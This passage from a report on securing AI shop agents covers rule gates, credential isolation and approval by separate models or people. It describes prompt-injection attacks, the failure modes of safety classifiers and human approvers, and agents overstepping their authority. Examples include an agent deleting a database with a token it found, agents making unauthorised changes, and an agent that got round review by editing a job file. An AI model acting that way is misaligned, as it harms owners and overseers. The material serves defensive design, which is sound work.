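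To look for violations the rules might have missed, the researchers had the largest of the five models judge each run against the original written policy. With feedback, it flagged 88 runs in which LeanGuard had allowed every call. Some of these were errors by the judge, which couldn't see all the trusted facts. Others showed real gaps in the rules, which did not, for example, stop agents from handing customers over to a human too early. In a few runs, another model, which stood in for the confirmation screen in these experiments, recorded approvals incorrectly.

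With feedback, the guarded agents completed about 25 fewer tasks than the unguarded ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The guard also prevented forbidden calls of the kind found in 28 unguarded runs. Whether it is worth using depends on how much harm a forbidden call does compared with an unfinished task. For the shop's owner, the retail tasks are the most relevant, and completion fell further there, from 73.9% to 66.0%. One retail rule, which allowed only one modification per order, was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls. Relaxing it might recover some of the loss.

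### The read-only test

The second test used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in areas such as finance, travel and medicine. The agents could read a customer's own records and public data but had no authority to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks, in which the user's request contains the malicious instruction, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. For indirect attacks, which use planted text, it fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

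Most of that collapse follows from the set-up. Agents solved 1,918 ordinary cases without the guard but failed them with it. In 992 of these, the guard had refused to register a medical patient, so the later steps had no patient to work on. Another 810 needed a change that nobody had authorised the agent to make, such as a booking or a trade. In travel, finance and law, the agents completed no ordinary tasks. No direct attack succeeded in those fields either, but a guard that blocks all bookings would also block fraudulent ones.

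Telecoms is the fairest test, because ordinary tasks there rarely require a change. The success rate on those tasks was almost the same, going from 75.1% to 75.3%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. This is good evidence that strict rules do little to reduce task success when the job fits within them. It doesn't show how well LeanGuard would separate good changes from bad ones if the agents had authority to make both.

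In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, the guard had allowed no call that changed anything. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false statement of company policy, a misreported bill or a manipulated diagnosis. Rules about tool calls can't prevent this, so the shop's free-text replies still need an approver.

### Feedback and repair

When agents were denied without feedback, they often tried again. One of the smaller models made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions. With feedback, it made 144 blocked calls while attempting 104. Across all five models, agents later met the missing requirement and properly completed 34 denied actions without feedback and 48 with it.

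Four of the five models completed more tasks when denials came with feedback than when they did not. The largest model completed fewer, at 71.2% against 75.9%, but feedback is unlikely to be the reason. It solved 43 tasks only in the runs without feedback, and for 35 of those, the corresponding run with feedback had no denials and therefore gave the model no feedback.

Feedback might also help an attacker who controls the model, though the experiment did not measure this. The model learns which rule stopped it and can use this to look for a gap in the rules. The gate still checks each new attempt, so the feedback helps the attacker only if there is a gap to find.

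Even with feedback, agents recovered only 9.1% of denied actions. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 denials by what would have fixed them:

| What the agent needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| A tool from its own set | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
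| Nothing, because the policy ruled the action out | 153 |

Editing the call can fix only the 252 denials over argument values. For these, Lean searched a short list of permitted edits without help from the model. For example, if an account had spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, Lean could reduce a proposed 70 units to 40, provided the task allowed a smaller amount. Lean found a provably acceptable edit for 88 of the 252 denials, usually within a few milliseconds. The search ran after the experiment, so no agent received a repaired call.

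The proof shows only that the rules allow the new call, so the customer may still not want it. In 18 of the repairs, the software would have charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate, which some travellers would not welcome. Another 64 repairs sent a refund back to the original payment method. The shop's agent can't send a refund to the wrong payment method, because code fills in the payment reference. Fewer repairs will be needed where code already builds the operation.

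### What different rule languages can express

Cedar rules can test who is making a request, what the action is, what it affects and any facts supplied with the request. Cedar evaluates each rule independently, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to using the language with agents. Cedar also keeps no memory between requests. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) identifies this as a limitation for agents whose actions must follow an order. The shop could still enforce its spending limit with Cedar, but other code would have to add up the refunds and supply the total as a fact.

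Two rule languages were designed specifically for agents. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) allows or forbids calls according to the tool's name and arguments, so a rule can restrict messages to one recipient. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, a rule might check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user. A rule can also respond by stopping the agent or running a different action.

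| Language | What a rule can test | Earlier actions | If no rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | The call, trusted facts and the journal | Yes, with time windows | Deny |
| Cedar | The requester, action, resource and supplied facts | Only as supplied facts | Deny |
| Progent | The tool's name and arguments | No, but the policy can change during a task | Deny |
| AgentSpec | The user's request, the planned action and the steps so far | Yes | Run the action |

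AgentSpec's checks are Python functions, so they can test almost anything, but it is hard to work out everything that a set of them permits. If a designer forgets to write a rule for a dangerous tool, AgentSpec also lets the agent use that tool, whereas the other three languages block it.

Progent and Cedar are more restricted, which lets a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, compare two policies over every possible request. But the restriction also means that Progent's rules can't directly test order or current state. Sankar and colleagues ran Progent on the same customer-service tasks and found forbidden calls in 2.6% of runs, against 2.0% with no guard, a difference that could be chance. Most of these calls broke rules about order or current state. The comparison favours LeanGuard, since its own rules defined which calls were forbidden.

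Some systems use a model to apply the rules. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's "policy-as-code" for an agent called CUGA. Its guard against harmful requests matches them to policies by keyword or similar meaning, and a model chooses when several policies match. In the paper's demonstration, the guard blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database, but the paper assumes that an attacker could get past it by rewording the request. A second check, which is much harder to evade by rewording, then looks for the names of risky tools in the agent's code and pauses for human approval.

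In *PolicyGuide* (2026), code blocks every call that would change something until a model judges, from facts that tools have confirmed, that the policy's conditions are met. The block is deterministic, but the release depends on the model's judgment, so a designer should treat the model as an approver and measure its errors.

### Turning written policy into rules

Most shops have a refund policy in ordinary language, and a model can draft rules from it in minutes. A model drafted the LeanGuard rules this way, and the researchers then reviewed and corrected them by hand. The review matters because a draft can be valid code and still misstate the policy.

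Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, write rules for a robot from a few examples. Of the actions the rules flagged as dangerous, 95.56% were dangerous, but the rules flagged only 70.96% of all dangerous actions. Newer models should do better, but a reviewer who reads only the rules may still find nothing wrong with them and not notice that others are missing.

Drafts can also be too strict. Mondl and colleagues used a model to turn an 88-rule policy for medical records into Cedar. Software checked the syntax and looked for contradictions, and a second model judged whether the meaning was right. They then replayed recorded runs through the rules. Among ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The researchers present this as broader coverage than an earlier set of 23 handwritten rules. But they did not measure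 whether an agent could still do its job, and a gate that denied every change would have blocked all 259. Because the runs were recorded, the agents also could not respond to a denial, for instance by asking for the confirmation that one of the most frequently broken rules required. The researchers warn that developers switch off protections that get in the way too often.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) divides the review into smaller pieces. A model turns each sentence of the written policy into a short condition, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, reads the condition beside its sentence and approves it. Software combines the approved conditions into two boundaries, one for requests that the final policy must allow and one for requests that it must deny. The model then writes the policy, and a solver checks it against both. If the policy fails, the solver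 returns a request that the policy gets wrong.

In one of the researchers' examples, band members and the producer may download the tracks on a musician's album, except those under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule, the solver produced a case in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. A reviewer can judge a case like that without knowing Cedar.

On 200 test policies, AutoCedar matched an independently prepared reference in 89.0% of cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. In 19 cases, it returned a policy that passed all its checks but still differed from the reference. The solver compares the policy with the approved conditions, which can be wrong. In the album example, a condition that tests only for the role "band member" would let a member of any band download the tracks. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check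 can catch this kind of error, so the reviewer has to notice it.

There may be no complete solution to the problem of translating a written policy into rules. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a faithful translation would agree with the written policy on every decision in every situation the system could reach. Nobody can check that directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous, and any automated judge of the match will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the shop's website promises refunds "within 30 days". A model could write a rule that counts from the order date or from the delivery date. Either rule would pass every technical check, and only the owner can decide which date she meant.

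She doesn't need to review every later change with equal care. In Progent, a model drafts a policy for each task and updates it as the agent learns more. A solver then compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one denied, it takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of updates needed approval on the AgentDojo benchmark.

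Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks on that benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. The evaluation assumed a careless user who accepted every expansion, so the improvement came from the policies themselves and does not show that the approval step works. The first draft of the policies, which the model wrote before reading any untrusted data, reduced the rate to 2.5% on its own.

Like plan-then-execute, Progent assumes that the user's request is honest, so it doesn't suit an agent that serves customers. The shop's refund rules should stay the same for everyone, and the model should draft changes to them only when the owner asks.

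## Keeping credentials and rules out of the model's reach

Suppose the shop's gate applies every refund rule correctly, but the payment company's secret key is stored in a settings file on the machine where the agent runs. The payment company pays out on any request that carries the key. If the agent can read files and reach the internet, it can send such a request itself without going through the gate. PocketOS lost its database after an agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

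An early version of Anthropic's hosting service for agents had the same weakness. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. (A container is a compartment on a computer with its own files and programs.) An attacker therefore only had to plant an instruction that got Claude to read its own environment, and could then use the credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions.

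Anthropic moved the tokens to where Claude's code could not reach them. It argues that relying on tokens with narrow permissions means guessing what a model can't do with them, and that such guesses become less safe as models improve. Narrow permissions are still worth having, because the program that now holds the tokens may contain mistakes.

### The executing service

At the shop, a refund would go through these steps:

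1. The agent runs in a container that holds no production credentials.
2. The harness sends its proposal (refund, order 4417, `arrived_broken`) to an executing service, a separate program that runs under its own account, preferably on another machine.
3. The service takes the customer's identity from the login session, builds the operation and applies the gate's rules.
4. If the rules allow the refund, the service fetches a credential from a vault, a store that releases secrets only to listed programs. The credential permits refunds and nothing else, and expires after a few minutes.
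5. The service calls the payment company, records the outcome and returns the result to the agent without the credential.

If the payment company issues only permanent keys, the service can still keep the key away from the agent, but a stolen key will work until somebody replaces it.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a working system of this kind for agents that maintain code repositories. In an ordinary job on GitHub's automation service, every process can read the job's keys. The agent instead runs in a container without secrets, reads the repository through a read-only connection and can only stage its changes. Once the agent exits, ordinary code discards any kind of change that the workflow's author did not permit. The code also enforces limits, such as three pull requests per run, and removes unwanted content such as web addresses. A separate job with limited permissions then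 applies the remaining changes. The agent doesn't hold the token for its own model either, because a proxy (a program that passes requests on) keeps it in a separate container.

Hiding a credential from an agent does not by itself limit what the agent can do with it. Anthropic's service connects each code repository in advance, so Claude can upload changes without handling the access token. An attacker can't steal that token through Claude, but could still steer Claude into uploading bad code. For other tools, a proxy fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call. Such a proxy limits the agent's actions only if it also checks what each call will do.

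The executing service has more power than any customer, which creates a risk that security specialists call the confused deputy. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, uses the term for cases where a user manipulates a powerful agent into doing what the user could not do directly. At the shop, one customer might try to talk the agent into cancelling another's order, so step 3 takes the customer's identity from the login session.

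The service also has to check every call afresh. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical scenarios, a company gives its customer-support agent broad access at start-up and never reviews that access. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component uses the old permissions to reach account functions, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Short-lived credentials reduce this danger only if a person or program reconsiders the permission at each renewal, because automatic renewal without a check makes the access effectively permanent.

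### Separate identities and separate powers

If the shop had one agent for customers and another for stock, and both used the same key, the supplier's records could not show which agent had ordered forty lamps. The owner also couldn't block one without blocking the other. The joint guidance therefore recommends giving each agent unique keys and blocking any unknown agent or key, according to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*. CyberScoop reports that the agencies also want credentials to be short-lived and all communication between agents and services to be encrypted.

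PegasusAI Studio, a website where scientists build and run large computations with the help of coding agents, does the opposite. Each agent runs under the user's own account, with a token that the platform issues to that user at the start of a session (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026, *Pegasus AI Studio*). The agent can never do anything the user couldn't, and the computing centre always knows whose allocation a job used, but the scheduler records the agent's jobs as the user's. This suits a research centre that holds users responsible for their agents. The shop's owner, however, needs to know whether she or the agent changed a price, and an agent running under her account would have all of her powers.

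Two linked identities would record both. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, propose a project to let access systems tell agents from people, and to link each agent to the user it acts for. They leave open how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The shop has an easier problem, because it has already listed its agent's ten operations:

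| Identity | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer agent | Search the catalogue, read the logged-in customer's orders, send proposals | Change a record, contact the payment company |
| Executing service | Issue refunds, cancel orders, change addresses, send approved messages | Delete customer records, edit the rules |
| Deletion job | Remove records past their retention date | Move money, edit the rules |
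| Owner's administrator account | Edit rules, caps and permissions | Alter the logs |

Read access needs limits as well. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. If the shop's database account could read every order, a planted note might get the agent to reveal another customer's address, even though the agent couldn't change any data.

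Test and production systems should have different accounts and keys, and no network route between them. The agent at PocketOS wrongly guessed that its deletion would affect only staging. With separate credentials, such a mistake produces an error message.

Limiting an agent's network access reduces the risk from credentials that the designer has overlooked, because the agent can do little with a key if it can't contact the company that issued it. GitHub puts the agent on a private network, where a firewall lets it reach only a list of permitted sites. Claude Code can be stricter. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, commands in its sandbox have no network access by default. The agent names the sites that a command needs, and an approval opens those sites for that command only.

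A list of permitted sites has to account for what each permitted service can do. In the OpenAI incident, the shared package service gave agents a route to the internet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that the service also let agents communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated, because agents in different runs could write to it. For every shared service, a designer should find out who can write to it and where it can send requests.

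### Protecting the rules, the logs and the agent's own settings

The agent's account should have no write access to the gate's code, the permission rules or the £50 cap. The executing service only needs to read them, so the owner can edit them from an administrator account that no agent uses.

Logs need the same protection, partly because the gate relies on them. If the agent could delete the record of yesterday's refund from the journal, the gate would find no earlier refund and allow a second one. Each service should send its records to a store that accepts new entries but no edits. GitHub keeps records at the firewall, the model proxy and the tool gateway, all outside the agent's container. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that harmful actions under a trusted agent's identity look legitimate in the records, so even when the log is protected, someone has to compare the records with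 what customers asked for.

Coding agents are harder to separate from their settings, because they often run on the user's machine, where the settings are ordinary files. PegasusAI Studio lets an agent edit the user's workflow and data folders freely, but asks the user before the agent writes anywhere else in the home directory. Thareja and colleagues added this rule during testing because they were concerned that an agent could change what it is allowed to do by writing to its own configuration or to a shell profile (a file of commands that run when a user opens a terminal). The user must also approve every job submitted to the shared computers, even after switching off confirmation for routine commands.

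The rule is sound, but the mechanism that enforces it is fairly weak. The prompts come from each coding agent's built-in permission system, and the agent runs under the user's account, which can normally write to all of these files. If the permission system missed a write, the operating system would probably allow it. The published evidence consists of case studies, mostly by the system's developers and their collaborators. The studies show that the controls worked in those cases but do not measure how well the controls would withstand an attack.

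Claude Code has a longer list of protected files, which includes shell profiles, its own settings and the folder where git keeps a project's history. It checks this list before the allow-rules in a user's settings, so those rules can't approve writes to protected files in advance. A downloaded project's settings file can't turn on the mode that skips permission checks, but it can select a mode that lets the agent edit files in the working folder without asking. Session transcripts have weaker protection in auto mode, where the reviewing model has instructions to block changes to them.

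### Broad allow-rules

People often weaken these boundaries themselves because approval prompts interrupt their work. Claude Code users can write allow-rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for the shell in June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, such as Python, to run any program. Because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives, such a rule permits almost anything in practice.

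The 5% and 43% could be shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, or only of people with a rule. About 97% of the people with a shell rule had a broad one under the first reading, and 48% did under the second. Either way, broad rules were common, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode, which also lets the agent write to protected files without a prompt. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing prompts with auto mode. They describe people using a coding agent at a terminal, so they don't show how often a shop would weaken its gate, but they do show how a rule someone wrote to stop one annoying prompt can remain in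 force for every later task.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Allow-rules normally apply before the classifier reviews a command, so a broad rule would let most commands skip review. To prevent this, when a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside rules that permit every shell command, any program run through an interpreter, or the run commands of package managers. Narrow rules, such as one that allows only `npm test`, still apply. Commands that the broad rules would have allowed now go to the classifier, so the protection depends on its judgement.

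Claude Code does not delete the broad rules, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode, so it is better to remove them from the settings file. Rules that deny an action apply in every mode, so they are better suited to firm prohibitions.

### An access audit

Software may not enforce a written rule. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that reserved gym classes beyond the permitted booking period. The gym's system apparently accepted these reservations despite the rule. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this.

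The shop's owner can look for gaps like this with an engineer's help:

1. Make a test copy of the system with invented customers, the payment company's test service and the same permissions as production.
2. Log in with the agent's own identity, from inside its container. An engineer's account would give different answers.
3. Attempt each withheld action directly, without asking the model. A model that declines to try has not tested anything.
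4. Record which component refused and why. "Permission denied" is a pass, but "file not found" may only mean that the test copy is incomplete.
5. Repeat the action with an identity that should be able to perform it. If this fails too, the earlier refusal proves little.
6. Check that the refusal appears in the log.

| Withheld action | Attempt | What should refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund without the gate | Call the payment company's test service | The firewall, and the payment company |
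| Delete a customer | Delete an invented record | The database |
| Read a stranger's order | Request it during another customer's session | The service that looks up orders |
| Raise the £50 cap | Write to the rules file | The operating system |
| Change a log entry | Edit yesterday's record | The log store |
| Reach production from the test copy | Try to log in, and stop there | The network, and the production login |

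When two components should each refuse the same action, the engineer should test them separately. If the firewall blocks the call to the payment company, the test doesn't show whether the agent also holds a working key, so the engineer can open the firewall in the test copy and try again. It is also worth withdrawing one of the agent's permissions during a session and checking that the next call fails, since this exposes software that checks permissions only at start-up.

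Any attempt that succeeds shows a route around the gate, which the owner should close before the agent runs again. If every attempt is refused, the audit has ruled out only the routes somebody thought to try. Unlike statistical testing, the audit gives no error rate, but it takes an afternoon, and the owner can repeat it whenever the agent gains a tool or a credential.

### Setup costs and lost flexibility

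An agent without credentials takes more work to build. GitHub calls this a fundamental trade-off between security and utility, because coding agents need compilers, scripts and much of the machine's existing setup. Copying all of that into the agent's container would have duplicated work and forced GitHub to open the firewall to more sites. Instead, GitHub gave the agent read-only access to the machine's files and hid selected folders. This takes careful configuration, and the agent can still read any sensitive folder that someone forgets to hide.

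Because GitHub's system holds back writes until the agent finishes, the agent can't see a change fail and try something else in the same run. That is acceptable for overnight repository maintenance but not when a customer is waiting to hear about her refund, so the shop's service has to process each proposal as it arrives.

The separation can also reduce delays. When Anthropic moved the harness out of the container, the model could start without waiting for a container, and the median wait for a first response fell by roughly 60%. This gain came from moving the harness, so a team that only adds a vault shouldn't expect it.

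The lasting drawback is that the agent can't improvise. If a supplier changes its login system, the agent has to stop and report the problem, even though it might have found a way to log in if it had the supplier's password. An engineer also has to add an action type, a rule and a permission for each new operation. These are modest drawbacks for ten stable operations, but they would be much larger for an agent whose work changes daily.

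The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, read strictly, would exclude refunds. That is sensible advice for a shop without the resources to keep any credentials or rules out of the agent's reach. A shop that can manage only some of this separation should start by removing the agent's access to credentials that can move money or delete data, and let it keep read-only access to the catalogue.

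## Choosing an approver other than the model that proposed

Fixed rules can check a refund against an order, but they can't check whether a letter to a customer is accurate or whether the reason for a £400 refund is believable. Proposals like these need approval from a person or a separate model.

Businesses have long arranged work so that nobody approves their own requests. A clerk who could both add suppliers to the accounts and approve payments could invent a supplier and pay himself. Many companies therefore have one employee add suppliers, another approve invoices and a third compare the payments with the bank statement. Accountants call this separation of duties. It also catches honest mistakes, because two people have to get the same thing wrong before money leaves the account. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar idea for computer security, which they called "separation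 of privilege". Their example was a bank's safe-deposit box that needs two keys.

A second person helps only if she can notice the clerk's mistakes, and she won't if she reads his summary instead of the invoice. Model approvers have the same weakness. Suppose the shop's agent makes 20 bad proposals a week, and a model approver missed 10% of the bad proposals in a test set that engineers wrote. If it does as well on the agent's proposals, two bad ones get through each week. But if both models misread delivery notes in the same way, the approver might miss half, and ten get through. The designer needs to know the approver's miss rate on the mistakes this agent makes.

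### What independence means for a model

The model that approves an action can differ from the one that proposed it in its instructions, its inputs or its weights (the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds).

| What differs | Example at the shop | What the two still share |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Code asks the agent, in the same conversation, to look for errors in its refund | Planted notes, wrong assumptions and blind spots |
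| Instructions and inputs | The same model starts a new conversation with the customer's message, the proposed call and the order record | Blind spots from training |
| Instructions, inputs and weights | A model from another developer gets the same material | Errors in the records, and mistakes that both models happen to make |

A human approver's independence also depends on their interests. A customer can confirm that she wants a refund, but someone else should decide whether the shop owes her one.

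### Models that check their own work

Asking a model to review its action in the same conversation works poorly. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models on code and computer-use tasks. They compared how a model rated an action in its own reply with how it rated the same action when a user presented it in a new conversation. The models tended to rate actions in their own replies as safer and more correct. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 in the conversation where it had leaked them.

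The loss of accuracy was also measurable on ordinary code. In a new conversation, the model rated working code above failing code about 99% of the time. When it rated its code in the same reply that contained it, the figure fell to 89%. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help. In new conversations, average ratings stayed within about half a point whether the prompt attributed the code to the model, to another model or to nobody.

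A developer can easily overlook this leniency, because it often disappeared when a model rated code that another model had written. An approver could therefore score 99% on prepared examples and then do much worse on its own proposals. The bias is easy to reduce, since Khullar and colleagues found that moving the action into a new conversation mostly avoids it. They used short, simple tasks and models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in a long session with a newer model is uncertain.

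It is less clear whether a model still favours its own work in a new conversation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it does, even when grading against written criteria, and that it is more lenient towards outputs it recognises as its own. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that uncertainty explains much of this apparent favouritism, because a model that got a question wrong is also less able to judge answers to it. They replaced each model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the verdict changed. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% chance of beating the right one, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined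 lost statistical significance.

An approver may let a bad refund through because it favours its own work or because it can't judge refunds. The shop loses the same amount either way, but the remedies differ. Using a different model would reduce favouritism, while an approver that can't judge refunds needs better facts or more ability.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, offer the broadest evidence for using different weights. They had models check answers to puzzles, mathematics problems and exam questions, and measured the gain as

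gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most when a model from another family checked them. The gain is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers, so if a model answers 70% of questions correctly and 85% of the accepted answers are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. A checker was more likely to accept a wrong answer when its own answers were similar to the other model's. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their answers as they work. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for older families.

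The study tested open-weight models on questions with known answers, so the direction of the result is a better guide for agents than its size. It also found that factual answers are harder to check than mathematical ones, because checking a fact takes about as much knowledge as producing it. An approver that reads the shop's letters therefore needs to be given the refund policy and the order record.

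### Checks that need no model

Some proposals go to a model for approval even though code could judge them. Nguyen, in *VerAct*, tested agents under constraints such as medication limits, financial thresholds and steps that must come before others. Having models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%. Nguyen attributes 62.9% of the trouble to confusion about time and 33.5% to arithmetic errors. VerAct instead lets the model propose an action and has symbolic code check it against explicit logical rules. Across 28,080 episodes with four models, it succeeded 80.1% of the time and violated no constraint. Guardrails that relied on generated code succeeded only 15.4% of the time.

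As with LeanGuard, the zero follows largely from the design, so the types of error are more informative. Code reliably counts the days since a delivery and adds up a customer's refunds, so the shop should never use a model for either. The experiment is of little help in deciding how to approve a letter of apology, which involves no calculation.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented case of a separate model that approves an agent's actions. By version 2.1.283, it was the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic describes the design as it stood in March 2026:

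1. Fixed rules release tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, along with commands that the user's narrow allow-rules cover.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which in March was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It first gives a one-word verdict, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
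4. If that verdict is to block, the same model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. After a denial, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. Three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, bring in the user. If no user is present, the session ends.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't use an explanation to mislead the classifier, for example by claiming that the user has already approved, and text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate filter scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

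Anthropic tried other combinations. Adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. The classifier missed the fewest when it was shown only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) similarly recommends that an evaluator judge an agent by records in outside systems, not by the agent's account of its work.

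When one agent delegates a task to another, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so every task looks authorised. The classifier therefore also reviews the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It reviews the second agent's actions again before the results go back to the first.

Auto mode's classifier has its own instructions and inputs, but its model comes from the same developer as the agent's. Lu and colleagues' findings suggest that a model from another family might catch more of Claude's mistakes, though nobody appears to have tested this on auto mode.

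### The March results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 of its employees' real tool calls, 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, real calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes most of the false blocks but also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped. That trade-off makes sense for a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands, but for deletions a designer might prefer to keep the actions blocked until a person reviews them. The 17% is also imprecise because it represents only about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

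In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history of a project. Sometimes it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's prompt to fix this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

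The shop would have the same trouble if its owner typed "sort out Ann Lee's order" and the agent proposed a full refund. An approving model would have to infer whether those words cover a refund, but with a confirmation screen like LeanGuard's, the owner could approve or reject it directly.

### A stress test on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on 128 requests they had written for tasks such as deleting old code branches or cancelling stale computing jobs. The requests were clear about the goal but often vague about its limits. For instance, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorised the agent to cancel one job but not others with similar names. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes, 142 of which went beyond what the user had authorised.

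| | Changes attempted | Unauthorised changes allowed | Authorised changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 160 | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits, which skip review | 93 | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All | 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The unreviewed edits violated complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked. When the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job, it opened the file that listed the jobs and deleted the entry. This bypassed the classifier, though the agent wasn't trying to evade it. Exempting edits from review is reasonable for source code but not for a file that controls a running system.

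The classifier also did badly on the changes it did review. Ji and colleagues suggest that it reacted to how broad a command looked, so it flagged a batch of deletions but allowed a single deletion of the wrong person's branch. Identifying the branch's owner would have required tool results that the design withholds from the classifier. A designer can solve this by having code look up the owner and pass on only that fact. Anthropic has since moved in this direction by giving the classifier information on whether a code repository is public or private and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, what that work is.

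The 81% miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's 52 real cases came from employees' ordinary work. Ji and colleagues tested one agent model on simulated systems in April 2026 and had Claude Opus label the actions. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%. A shop whose customers often make vague requests could well see a miss rate far above 17%, and can only find out by measuring it on their requests.

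### People at the prompt

A person asked to approve the difficult cases may not review them carefully. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and it is hard to stay alert when almost every request is harmless.

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

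Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of these, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' chance of noticing a command had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. A tired person and a classifier may well overlook some of the same commands, so a designer can't multiply their miss rates as though they were independent.

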